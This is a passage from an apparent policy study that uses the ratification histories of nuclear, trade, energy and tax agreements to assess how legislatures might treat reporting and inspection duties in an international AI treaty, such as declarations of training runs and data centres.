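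The agency responded in two stages. In January 1996 it began introducing measures under its existing powers, including environmental sampling, remote monitoring and some no-notice inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. No legislature had to approve them. The second stage needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, for each state to conclude. Some experts had thought it unnecessary because the old agreements already allowed "special inspections" when a state's information was inadequate. But the agency had rarely used that power, and most of those involved came to prefer a standard set of duties to case-by-case demands.

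That choice meant asking every government for its consent again. Negotiators could avoid this by giving an AI agency broad powers at the start, so that it could tighten its checks later without a new treaty. But legislators might refuse to approve powers whose future use they could not predict.

The protocol's wider declaration covers places where there may be no nuclear material, such as research laboratories and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site and can ask to visit other locations to resolve a question or inconsistency. They can also take samples and test them for traces of undeclared work. The duties to report research and manufacturing are the closest to what an AI treaty might require, since a government would have to find out what laboratories and chip factories were doing before it could report it.

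The new powers produced results in South Korea. For years, according to Hibbs, the country had denied carrying out undeclared nuclear activities, and it refused the agency's informal request to see laser equipment that was later found to have been used to enrich uranium. It began applying the protocol in February 2004, and six months later the IAEA reported undeclared enrichment and plutonium separation. Canada and Sweden disclosed past nuclear activities themselves because they expected the agency to look closely.

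By 30 June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. Of these, 138 had the comprehensive safeguards that the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons. The other six were India and the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

Joining the Additional Protocol takes work, but it can lead to fewer inspections later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect a country's declared sites less often once it reaches the "broader conclusion" that the country has no undeclared activities. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counted 75 states with this finding and 63 still under evaluation. Rockwood (2018), in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, surveyed 20 states that had joined. They reported having to change laws, train staff and find money, but nearly all received fewer inspections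 afterwards, and they judged the benefits greater than the difficulties. States that had refused the protocol might have answered differently. Even so, an AI agency could offer legislatures a similar bargain, with fewer inspections for countries whose declarations had proved reliable.

### The American route to ratification

The United States was one of the protocol's main advocates but took ten and a half years to join.

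| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 12 June 1998 | – |
| President sends the protocol to the Senate | 9 May 2002 | 3 years 11 months |
| Senate gives its consent | 31 March 2004 | 1 year 11 months |
| Implementing legislation becomes law | 18 December 2006 | 2 years 9 months |
| Entry into force | 6 January 2009 | 2 years 1 month |

The Senate's review was the shortest step. The executive branch took nearly four years to submit the protocol, and another two to write regulations and prepare sites after Congress passed the law. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) suggests that preparing research laboratories for inspectors may explain the delay. A country with nuclear weapons has to separate its civilian work from its military work before opening the civilian part to inspectors,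 and the two are close together at several national laboratories. The wait for implementing legislation also fits Kelley and Pevehouse's finding that treaties needing new laws take longer, although here most of that wait came after the Senate's consent.

The NPT did not oblige the United States to accept any of this. Its reasons for doing so go back to the 1960s, when industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not their American competitors. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to the IAEA as well. Uribe and colleagues find the same purpose in the nuclear powers' later safeguards agreements, which were meant to show other states that safeguards would not put them "at a commercial disadvantage". Congress endorsed the protocol as a way to demonstrate support for non-proliferation.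 The United States therefore had little to gain from what inspectors might find on its territory, but it hoped its example would persuade other governments to let inspectors in.

This made the national security exclusion easy to justify, since inspectors did not need to see American weapons work for the example to be useful. The exclusion covers everything under the Department of Defense, including some sites that contractors own and run. The United States can use the exclusion without giving the IAEA a reason, and Uribe and colleagues note that it could in theory block inspectors' access entirely. The model allows managed access for purposes such as protecting commercial secrets, and the American text extends this to national security.

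With these protections already in the text, the Senate consented without a roll-call vote. It attached two conditions, compared with 28 on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and did not try to narrow what the United States had agreed to declare. Before ratifying, the president had to certify that rules for using the exclusion and managed access would be in place within 180 days, and that officials would have assessed the security risks at sites open to inspection.

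Congress was stricter in the implementing legislation, which it passed as part of a 2006 law on nuclear cooperation with India. The act bars inspectors who come from countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism and requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times. It also prohibits the government from declaring any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. If an owner refuses entry, officials need a warrant. Senator John Ensign proposed a further restriction to prevent inspectors' equipment from being used for espionage, but the Senate rejected it by a wide margin.

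The ban on certain nationalities closely resembles Condition 31, which the Senate removed from its chemical weapons resolution in 1997. In 2006 the ban became law with little controversy. The attacks of September 2001 may explain part of the change. It probably also helped that the ban was in the same bill as the India agreement, because senators who cared about the agreement had little reason to defeat the bill over the nationality of inspectors. As with chemical weapons, the second vote tightened terms that the first had left unchanged.

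The other nuclear-armed states that joined gave up less than the United States, on paper at least. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* and Uribe and colleagues describe large differences:

| State | What it reports | Inspectors' access under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Everything in the model text, subject to the exclusion | Yes, subject to the exclusion |
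| Britain and France | Mainly activities linked to states without nuclear weapons | Yes, for the same limited purpose |
| Russia and China | Trade and cooperation with states without nuclear weapons | None |
| India | Nuclear-related exports | None |

Rockwood notes that the IAEA's board told the agency to require states without nuclear weapons to accept every measure in the model text, while each nuclear power could choose the measures it considered useful. The exclusion may have helped the protocol win Senate approval, but the unequal terms gave other governments a reason to refuse it. In Putnam's terms, an exemption can enlarge one country's win-set and shrink another's. An AI treaty that let the United States and China decide which data centres to report could likewise shrink the win-sets of countries that had to report all of theirs.

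### Governments that refused to sign

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies listed eight states with significant nuclear activities, including Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, that had not begun negotiating a protocol by October 2024. Their legislatures have never had a text to consider, so these cases show why governments refuse but are only indirect evidence of what legislators would do.

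Brazil has raised two objections, one commercial and one about fairness. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, arguing that the design was a valuable national secret, and inspectors eventually agreed to see the surrounding pipes and equipment instead. Brazil also plans a nuclear-powered submarine, and its navy developed the enrichment technology. The fairness objection appears in Brazil's 2008 defence strategy, which rejected any additional NPT duties until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Hibbs reports that Brazil pressed this argument in talks with the United States.

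VERTIC's article replies that managed access already protects legitimate commercial and security interests. It predicts that other countries will conclude that the holdouts "are worried about what the IAEA will find". This seems too harsh on Brazil, which has accepted comprehensive safeguards. Since 1991 a joint agency with Argentina, ABACC, has also inspected both countries' facilities. The dispute at Resende ended in a compromise, which suggests that commercial secrecy alone would not have prevented Brazil from joining. An objection about fairness is harder to answer, because no confidentiality rule would make the nuclear powers disarm.

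Argentina and Brazil both say publicly that their joint inspection agency, ABACC, makes the Additional Protocol unnecessary. According to Hibbs, Argentine officials have privately told foreign counterparts that Brazil's refusal to join troubles them, because ABACC cannot inspect at short notice. But Argentina might not join unless Brazil joins at the same time. Rival AI powers could reach a similar deadlock, with each willing to report only if the other does too.

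Egypt wants Israel to join the NPT, or the Middle East to become a zone free of nuclear weapons, before accepting further duties, including the protocol. Israel has never joined the treaty, and most experts believe it has nuclear weapons. Some diplomats told Hibbs that Egypt opposed new verification commitments in principle, so Israel may not be its only reason. Confidentiality rules or lighter inspections would not satisfy a government that was refusing in order to put pressure on a third country.

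Saudi Arabia was not on the centre's list of signatories either. It was exempt from most routine inspections for many years because it had very little nuclear material. The IAEA reports that Saudi Arabia gave up this exemption in 2024, but that step did not commit it to the protocol. The kingdom wants nuclear power and has sought American technology, so it can offer to accept the protocol in return. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would develop a bomb if Iran did, and a government that wants to keep that option open has a reason to limit inspections. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates did accept the protocol, as part of a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington, and the protocol took effect there in December 2010.

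States that refuse the protocol have faced few consequences. Russia is building Egypt's first nuclear power station although Egypt has no protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, began to require the protocol for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil, a member, objected, and the group agreed to accept a regional inspection system such as ABACC as a substitute. When Hibbs wrote, only Australia explicitly required the protocol for all nuclear trade. American chemical companies, by contrast, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because they would have lost sales if the United States had stayed outside it. A rule that only reporting countries could buy advanced AI chips would create a similar incentive if the main exporters enforced it.

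### Iran's parliament and the inspectors

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003, after the IAEA found that the country had concealed nuclear work for eighteen years. The government began applying the protocol without waiting for parliament, which has never ratified it. In November 2005 parliament passed a law that required the government to stop this voluntary cooperation if the IAEA referred Iran to the UN Security Council. The agency's board referred Iran in February 2006, and the government stopped applying the protocol.

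Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran again applied the protocol provisionally and promised to seek ratification by late 2023. But President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior nuclear scientist, and Iranian officials blamed Israel. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the protocol unless the other parties lifted banking and oil sanctions within two months. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the law because it would hinder diplomacy, but stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

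Provisional application let inspectors start work years before any ratification vote. It also let parliament end the arrangement with an ordinary law without breaking a treaty. The same could happen to a voluntary AI reporting scheme that a government set up in the hope that legislators would approve it later.

In 2025 Iran's parliament went further and ordered the government to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. On 12 June the IAEA board had found that Iran had breached its basic safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Parliament then approved the suspension, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr. Cooperation could resume once conditions were met, including security for nuclear sites and scientists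 and respect for Iran's right to enrich uranium.

The president signed the law on 2 July 2025. The IAEA responded that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to an agency report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. Iran ratified its safeguards agreement in the 1970s and, unlike the protocol, it has bound the country ever since. The law therefore required the government to disregard a binding obligation. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections, but Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November.

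A second war began in February 2026, and in late March Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the NPT. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for parliament's national security committee, argued that the treaty had "brought us no benefit" because it had not prevented attacks on nuclear sites. On 9 September the IAEA board voted 23–3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any response. Eleven days after the vote, lawmakers submitted another withdrawal bill and asked for it to be considered under the fastest procedure.

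Parliament had still not voted on withdrawal in November. The committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said parliament would urgently pass a bill once the state had decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Any bill would also need approval from the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that reviews legislation. Azizi's remark suggests that parliament follows the leadership on the biggest questions, so its votes are weak evidence of what legislators would choose for themselves. The 2020 law is better evidence, because the elected government had opposed it.

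Some lawmakers also object to what inspectors might learn. One member of parliament, Nasrollah Pejmanfar, said that the treaty had given enemies a way to infiltrate the country and that visits by the IAEA's head had caused great damage, Mehr reports. This is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring helps an adversary attack. There is no public evidence that Israel or the United States chose targets from inspectors' data, and they had little need to. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, before inspectors had visited it, and Western intelligence agencies knew about the underground plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. But after an attack on inspected sites, legislators can oppose inspections without proof of a leak. If an attacker struck a data centre that a government had declared under an AI treaty, other legislatures would probably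 reconsider their own declarations.

The interruption has left a large gap in what the IAEA knows. Before June 2025, it estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities. The agency said in November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

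### The Senate's rejection of the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its network of 321 monitoring stations is designed to record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and airborne radioactivity, and every member can use the data. Members can also request an inspection of a suspected test site. Unlike the Additional Protocol, the treaty limits weapons as well as requiring states to provide information.

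President Bill Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Helms, who still chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the administration submitted two other agreements that he wanted to defeat. Democrats demanded action, and on 30 September 1999 Trent Lott, the majority leader, surprised them by offering a vote within two weeks. They accepted, then realised that they were far short of 67 votes. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a few conservatives refused to release the Senate from its agreement to vote. On 13 October, 48 senators, including only four Republicans, voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it and one voted "present".

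Many opponents objected to the ban itself. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relied on computer models and laboratory experiments to check that its ageing warheads still worked. The directors of the weapons laboratories told senators that these methods were promising but would take years to prove. Six former defence secretaries warned in a joint letter that the arsenal would become less reliable under a permanent ban.

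The other main complaint was that the treaty would not catch cheats. The monitoring network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, roughly a fifteenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Opponents argued in 1999 that Russia or China could learn something useful from smaller tests, or could muffle a larger one by setting it off in an underground cavern. They also complained that inspections would be too hard to obtain, because 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each request. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless its council votes to stop it, and critics had complained in 1997 that foreign inspectors could enter American sites too easily.

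Even Richard Lugar, who had defended the chemical treaty's inspections, voted against the test ban. He said he had little confidence in its verification and enforcement and was concerned about the safety of the American arsenal. Lugar was trusted on arms control, and his opposition made it harder for wavering Republicans to vote yes.

Supporters replied that the treaty would give the United States more information than it had. The Clinton administration pointed out that the network would include 31 stations in Russia and 11 in China, some in places that American sensors covered poorly. Later experience partly supports this argument. In October 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. But North Korea made no serious effort to hide that explosion, so its detection does not show whether the network would detect a muffled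 one.

Senators hardly mentioned the data that the United States itself would supply. Seismic readings from American soil reveal little that a foreign government could exploit, and no industry had to disclose its records. Later decisions by Congress confirm that sharing data was not the obstacle. The United States has never ratified the treaty, but it has kept sending data to Vienna and paying a large share of the network's costs. In 2017 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Joe Wilson, who both opposed the treaty, proposed cutting American funds for the organisation that runs the network, but their bill exempted the monitoring system.

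An AI treaty that capped the size of training runs would probably face both objections that senators raised to the test ban in 1999. Senators would ask whether the cap would weaken American AI and whether China could evade it. Negotiators could answer the second question only by demanding more information from every member, including the United States, and American AI companies have much more to lose from disclosure than the owners of a seismic station do.

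## Trade and oil agreements that require market and company data

Governments have repeatedly agreed to give international bodies data on prices, supply contracts and subsidies, even though such data is more useful to a competitor than seismic readings. The United States joined two organisations that collect it, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Energy Agency, without asking the Senate for a two-thirds vote. An earlier agreement, the Havana Charter of 1948, never took effect because Congress did not approve it.

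### The Havana Charter

During and after the Second World War, American and British officials planned an International Trade Organization (ITO), a United Nations agency that would oversee rules on tariffs, import quotas and cartels. Delegates completed its charter at Havana in March 1948, and 53 countries signed the final act, according to Toye's *The International Trade Organization*.

Most of the information the charter required was routine. Article 39, which the National Library of New Zealand reproduces, obliged members to send the ITO figures on their imports and exports, their customs revenue and, where they could readily determine them, their subsidies to trade. The figures had to be only as prompt and detailed as was "reasonably practicable".

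The duties that intruded most on companies concerned cartels. Under the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*, the ITO could investigate a complaint and ask governments for information from the businesses involved. A government could withhold information that it considered inessential to the investigation and whose disclosure would substantially damage a company's legitimate interests. But it had to describe in general terms what it was withholding and explain why the ITO did not need it. The United States does not have to give the IAEA such an explanation when it uses its national security exclusion.

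In April 1949, President Harry Truman asked Congress to authorise US membership of the International Trade Organisation (Truman Library, 1949). The British government expected Congress to vote on a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. In a confidential Cabinet paper, *The Havana Charter for an International Trade Organisation* (1949), the Board of Trade's minister reported that informed opinion put the odds fairly strongly in favour of approval. Britain would join only if the United States did. He therefore proposed putting a motion of approval before Parliament first, so that Congress would bear the full blame if it blocked the project.

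Congress never voted on the charter. Toye describes an alliance against it between protectionists, who feared an international "superstate", and business groups that favoured freer trade but thought the charter contained too many exemptions. American investors also disliked its weak protection for their property abroad. In May 1948 Clair Wilcox, one of the American negotiators, privately told a group of advisers that the charter would restrain other countries while leaving the United States free to do everything it wanted to do. The administration could not use this argument against the critics in public, because the other countries also had to ratify. Officials defending an AI treaty would face the same problem if they assured senators that its exclusions protected American laboratories while foreign ones had to report in full.

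The charter also had to compete with other business for Congress's time. In the US State Department's *Draft Statement by the Secretary of State* (1950), Dean Acheson planned to tell a House committee that the charter was "not an emergency measure". Five months later the Korean War began, and Congress had emergencies to deal with. The administration dropped the charter that December. In its *Circular telegram*, the State Department told American diplomats to explain that the world's legislatures would take too long over the charter and that it was a bad time to launch large new organisations.

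The information duties probably had little to do with the charter's failure. Toye records many objections to the charter but none to its demand for statistics, most of which customs services already collected. The cartel investigations may have added to the fear of a superstate, though governments' right to withhold business secrets would have limited what the ITO could learn. The charter needed only simple majorities and its reporting duties were mild, but it still failed because its other terms had powerful opponents.

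### The security exception in Article XXI(a)

After the charter failed, governments kept using the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries had negotiated in 1947. According to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1947*, they had planned to apply it provisionally until the Havana conference and Congress had approved the charter. They applied it provisionally for almost half a century. The United States took part without a vote in Congress on the agreement itself because a 1934 law let the president cut tariffs.

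Article XXI(a) of the GATT lets a party withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The words "it considers" leave that judgement to the government that holds the information. Article XXI(b) lets governments take protective action in listed circumstances, such as war or trade in arms. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could check whether those circumstances existed. Paragraph (a) has no such list, so a panel would have little to check beyond whether the government was acting in good faith.

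The United States relied on this exception as early as 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls and asked for details. American officials supplied some, but refused to name the goods they considered most strategic. In 1982 the GATT's members agreed to tell each other as much as possible about trade measures taken on security grounds, but they made even this promise subject to Article XXI(a).

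The exception covers a small part of what governments report under a trade agreement, since few tariffs or farm subsidies have military importance, but it could cover almost everything they report under an AI treaty. A government could plausibly claim that the size of its largest training runs, the location of its data centres and the capabilities of its unreleased models all affect its essential security. The familiar wording would reassure legislators, but copying it might make reporting voluntary in practice. The charter's rule on cartel investigations is a better model, because it required a state that withheld information to say so and give a reason.

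### How Congress approved the WTO

The WTO replaced the GATT's provisional arrangements in 1995. Its agreements require members to notify each other of many kinds of trade measure, including subsidies, technical regulations and import licensing rules. Congress approved the agreements in the Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994, under a "fast-track" procedure that allowed no amendments. The House passed the bill by 288 votes to 146 and the Senate by 76 to 24. The Senate also had to waive budget rules, because lower tariffs would reduce government revenue. The waiver needed 60 votes rather than a simple majority, and it got 68.

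Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, argued that the agreement affected American sovereignty so much that it had to go to the Senate as a treaty. The administration disagreed and followed its usual practice for trade. The Senate's final vote would have met the two-thirds requirement anyway, so the lower threshold may not have decided the result. But it did weaken the opponents' bargaining position, because 34 senators could not hold up the bill to win concessions, as opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention did three years later. Senators also could not attach conditions on the floor.

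The debate over sovereignty was mainly about who would settle disputes. A government that lost a case under the GATT could block the ruling, but a WTO ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Critics as far apart as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan warned that foreign panels would overturn American laws. Supporters replied that a panel could authorise trade retaliation but could not change a statute. The act also provided that American law would prevail over the agreements in any conflict.

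Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, endorsed the bill after President Bill Clinton agreed to support a commission of federal judges to review rulings against the United States. Three unreasonable rulings within five years would have led to a vote on withdrawal. Congress never set up the commission, but the act separately lets members propose withdrawal every five years. The House rejected such proposals by large margins in 2000 and 2005. An exit vote like this might reassure legislators who worry about how an AI agency would behave, but it would also make other countries less sure that the United States would keep reporting.

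Notification duties played little part in the debate. They covered government measures more than company secrets, and American exporters wanted to know what foreign governments were paying their competitors. Exporters could also name specific foreign tariffs that would fall, and drug, software and film companies would get stronger protection for their patents and copyrights abroad.

### Poor compliance with subsidy notifications

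The WTO's agreement on subsidies requires each member to notify the WTO of the subsidies it gives to particular companies or industries, including their purpose, amount and duration. The share of members that failed to do so rose from 25 percent in 1995 to 48 percent in 2017, according to WTO Secretariat figures reported by the journalist Sharon Atieno. When she wrote, 77 members had not submitted their notifications for 2017, and 55 had still not submitted theirs for 2013.

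In October 2026 the subsidies committee's chair expressed "serious concern" about persistently low compliance, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The next month the council that oversees trade in goods decided to improve its annual reports on notifications, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

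Some governments lack the staff to find and describe all their subsidies, and the WTO (2026) has organised training for officials from developing countries. Others have a reason not to report subsidies, because a notification helps trading partners build a legal case against the subsidy. This is the adaptation cost in Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma, and a government can avoid it by not reporting. WTO rules let other members draw attention to unreported subsidies, but this only works if someone else already has the information. In 2011 the United States did this for nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes and about 50 Indian ones.

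Legislatures may have accepted the notification duties easily because states face only minor consequences for breaking them. Legislatures could approve an AI treaty just as easily, but the agency would still learn little if half the members left their entries in a register of training runs blank.

### What oil companies had to report

The International Energy Agency was created in response to the 1973 oil crisis, when Arab producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States. Lock (1979) writes in *International and Domestic Information Systems on the International Oil Market* that American oil companies had until then conducted diplomacy abroad almost like independent states, while their own government knew little about their negotiations. Lock was a lawyer at the US Department of Energy, which collected the new data, so he had reason to stress the need for it.

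In November 1974 sixteen governments concluded the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (United Nations, 1977). Each promised to keep enough oil in reserve to last 60 days without imports, later 90, and to share oil if the group's supplies fell by at least 7 percent. Sharing depended on accurate figures. Suppose a country may consume 93 units a day in an emergency and has to draw 13 from its reserves. It is entitled to a supply of 80. If its own production and imports come to 75, other members owe it 5. If it reports only 70, they owe it 10. Governments that might have to give up oil therefore had a strong interest in checking everyone's data, including their own companies' data.

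The agreement set up an information system with two sections. The special section covered what the agency needed for emergencies, such as stocks, consumption and transport. The general section dealt with the companies themselves and ran all the time. Governments had to supply information on:

- corporate structure, balance sheets, profits and taxes paid
- capital investments
- the terms on which companies obtained crude oil
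- current production and expected changes
- how companies divided their crude oil between affiliates and other customers
- stocks, costs and prices, including the prices that companies charged their own affiliates

Each government also had to make sure that oil companies in its territory gave it the necessary data. The agreement listed only the subjects the data would cover, and left a standing group of officials to propose the precise data after consulting the companies. The agency's board could then settle these details by majority vote, but needed unanimity to add a subject. Legislators could therefore read the limits in advance, and the agency could adjust its forms without a new treaty. The IAEA lacked this flexibility in 1997 and had to ask each state to accept the Additional Protocol.

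### How the energy agreement protected secrets

The agreement did not require governments to supply the most sensitive material through the general section, namely information on patents, manufacturing processes, individual sales, customer lists, tax returns and geological surveys. Governments had to report in a way that would not harm competition. A government also could not use the general section to obtain information about a company that its own laws would not have let it demand if the company had operated only in that country. Without that rule, information that a multinational company disclosed to one government might have reached all sixteen.

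Lock explains that, in practice, most of the data reached the agency as totals that did not identify companies. The US government classified most of what it received back from the agency as sensitive for national security. For some subjects, including exploration prospects and the terms of access to crude oil, officials regularly consulted individual companies instead of collecting standard reports. The main safeguards were in the treaty itself, where legislators could see them before acting.

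### The American law of 1975

The United States treated the energy agreement as an executive agreement and applied it provisionally from the start, as far as existing law allowed. It gave its final consent on 9 January 1976, 18 days after the Energy Policy and Conservation Act became law and gave the government the remaining powers it needed.

US officials could already collect much of the data, because a law passed in early 1974 let the federal energy administrator demand reports from anyone in the energy supply business. New Zealand's legislators gave their government wider enforcement powers for the same agreement through the *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*, which covers demands for information, entry to premises, search warrants and the liability of company directors.

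The American act mainly dealt with passing the data on and protecting the companies. Section 254 let the secretary of state send the agency the information the agreement required. Officials first had to combine trade secrets and commercial data so that, as far as feasible, nobody could identify the company they came from. They could send more detailed data if the president certified that the agency had adequate security measures, a requirement much like the one the Senate placed on intelligence sharing in 1997. The president could also stop any transfer that would harm competition or national security. Congress added this national security exclusion through implementing legislation, as it did again in 1998 for chemical weapons inspections.

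Companies also worried that they could break antitrust law by meeting competitors to discuss supplies and divide up oil, or break a contract by diverting a cargo to another country. The Federal Register (1998) explains that Congress responded with section 252, which authorised voluntary agreements among companies to carry out the programme's information and allocation provisions. The section also gave participants a limited defence against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims. A federal employee had to chair the meetings at which companies developed such an agreement, and antitrust officials monitored the work. Some American oil companies joined a voluntary agreement in 1976.

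Congress was more cautious about forcing companies to share oil. Under the US Code's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program*, a rule requiring them to do so can take effect only during an international supply emergency and after the agency has activated the allocation system.

Companies still resisted when the reporting became more demanding. In the late 1970s the Department of Energy proposed that large buyers report all the material terms of their contracts with foreign oil-producing governments, and tell it about negotiations that might lead to new ones. Many companies asked to keep the voluntary consultations instead, and most were worried mainly about confidentiality. The department adopted the rule anyway because it did not think occasional conversations would produce systematic data. It promised to restrict access to the reports within the government, and it could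 withhold trade secrets under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act.

Lock called the information system almost an afterthought but thought it might prove "one of the more solid achievements of the Agreement". The text of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* on Likumi.lv, a Latvian legal site, includes amendments up to February 2022 and still provides for the system.

### Majorities, exceptions and support from industry

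All three agreements needed only ordinary majorities in Congress and protected sensitive information. They differed more in what they offered American industry.

| Agreement | Protection for information | What American industry expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havana Charter | Right to withhold business secrets, with reasons | Freer trade, but many exemptions for other countries and weak protection for investors | No vote in Congress |
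| WTO agreements | Article XXI(a) | Lower foreign tariffs and stronger patents and copyrights | Approved in 1994 |
| Energy agreement | Exclusions, combined data and a presidential veto | Shared oil in a crisis and a defence against antitrust claims | Implementing law passed in 1975 |

Industry support is the most obvious difference between the charter and the two agreements that succeeded, though three cases are too few to show that it was decisive. The oil embargo had made the lack of an agreement look dangerous, while the Korean War distracted Congress from the charter. The votes also covered much more than information. The 1975 act created the country's strategic oil reserve and set fuel economy standards for cars, so a member of Congress could support it without having a view on the energy agency.

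AI companies might value an antitrust defence as well. Competitors that compared dangerous capabilities, or agreed to delay releasing a model, could face the same legal risk as oil companies that divided up supplies. Combining company data would protect AI companies' confidential figures less, because frontier AI has so few producers. Suppose two companies own all of a country's most advanced AI chips, and its government reports a total of 500,000. A company that owns 300,000 can work out that its rival owns 200,000. An agency could avoid this by keeping the total secret or publishing only a range, but it would then have to persuade legislators that its staff could keep the exact figure confidential.

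Negotiators would also need to offer companies something as definite as a lower tariff. Members could, for example, accept each other's safety tests, so that a company reporting to the agency could sell a model abroad without repeating the tests in every country. Companies with large foreign sales would then have a reason to lobby for the treaty, but a laboratory that worked mainly for its own government would gain very little.

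## Disputes over tax, bank and disease data

Congress paid little attention to reporting duties when they came with tariff cuts or an oil-sharing scheme. But tax treaties, a deal on bank transfers and the international rules on disease outbreaks caused arguments about the information itself. Outbreak reports are the closer precedent for an AI treaty because they go to a UN agency, the World Health Organization (WHO), while tax and bank data went to other governments. Congress did not vote, though, when the United States accepted the outbreak rules or when it later rejected amendments to them.

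### Rand Paul and the tax treaties

Tax treaties stop two countries from taxing the same income twice. They also let each country's tax authority get information from the other about taxpayers, including their bank accounts. Before 2011, the US Senate generally approved these treaties within a year or two of signature.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who entered the Senate in January 2011, objected to the exchange of information under new tax treaties. He argued that earlier treaties had focused on suspected fraud, while the new ones let governments obtain any records that "may be relevant" to tax collection. He believed this violated the Fourth Amendment, which opponents of chemical weapons inspections had also invoked. Roll Call's *Tax Treaties at Standstill in Senate Over Privacy Issues* (2014) quotes his warning about "bulk collection of data on everyone who lives overseas".

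Senator Rand Paul held up tax treaties for years, though he never had the votes to defeat one. The Senate usually brings uncontroversial treaties to the floor by unanimous consent, and he withheld his. Sixty senators could have overruled him, but that could have taken up to 30 hours of debate, and for years no majority leader thought a tax treaty worth the time. The Foreign Relations Committee kept approving the treaties, but they went back to the committee whenever a Congress ended without a vote. Kelley and Pevehouse's theory that treaties compete for the Senate's time fits this case very well.

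Paul and the Treasury tried to find a compromise, and Paul told Tax Notes that they were close to an agreement when the Treasury broke off the talks. In July 2019 Mitch McConnell, the majority leader and Kentucky's other Republican senator, forced a vote on the treaties. The US Chamber of Commerce and several large companies had lobbied for them, and McConnell complained that the delays had cost American businesses millions of dollars.

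On 16 July Paul proposed an amendment that would have required officials to have individual suspicion of a person before obtaining their records. Jim Risch, the committee's chairman, replied in the Congressional Record that the treaties already protected taxpayers to the standard of American domestic law. He added that a material change would need the other country's consent and could delay the treaties for years more. Paul said the countries concerned had assured him that they would accept the change. The Senate rejected his amendment by 92 votes to 4, then approved an update to the treaty with Spain by 94 to 2.

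The Senate approved similar tax treaty updates with Switzerland, Japan and Luxembourg the next day. According to The Hill's *Senate approves long-delayed tax treaties in win for business*, only Paul and Mike Lee of Utah opposed all four agreements, and Dick Durbin of Illinois also opposed the Luxembourg one. Paul had delayed the four agreements for four to nine years without changing their privacy terms. In Roll Call's *McConnell-backed tax treaties sail through Senate, despite Paul* (2019), he accuses McConnell of having "sabotaged" his efforts.

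Paul's amendment would have protected people against speculative searches of their accounts, but it would also have made it harder to find tax evaders whom nobody yet suspected. Finding them is a large part of the reason for exchanging records. A compromise might still have been possible, because he said he supported the relief from double taxation.

The Senate did not approve a tax treaty with Chile until June 2023, when it voted 95 to 2 in favor. *The Senate Provides Its Advice and Consent to Ratification* (2023) attributes the vote to concern about lithium, a metal used in batteries, of which Chile has the world's largest reserves. Without the treaty, Chile's tax rate on Albemarle, an American lithium producer, would have risen from 35 to 44 percent in 2027, while its Chinese competitors kept the lower rate. The Senate attached two reservations, which concerned a 2017 tax law rather than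 privacy. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2026 that no tax treaty had advanced that far since.

### The multilateral tax protocol

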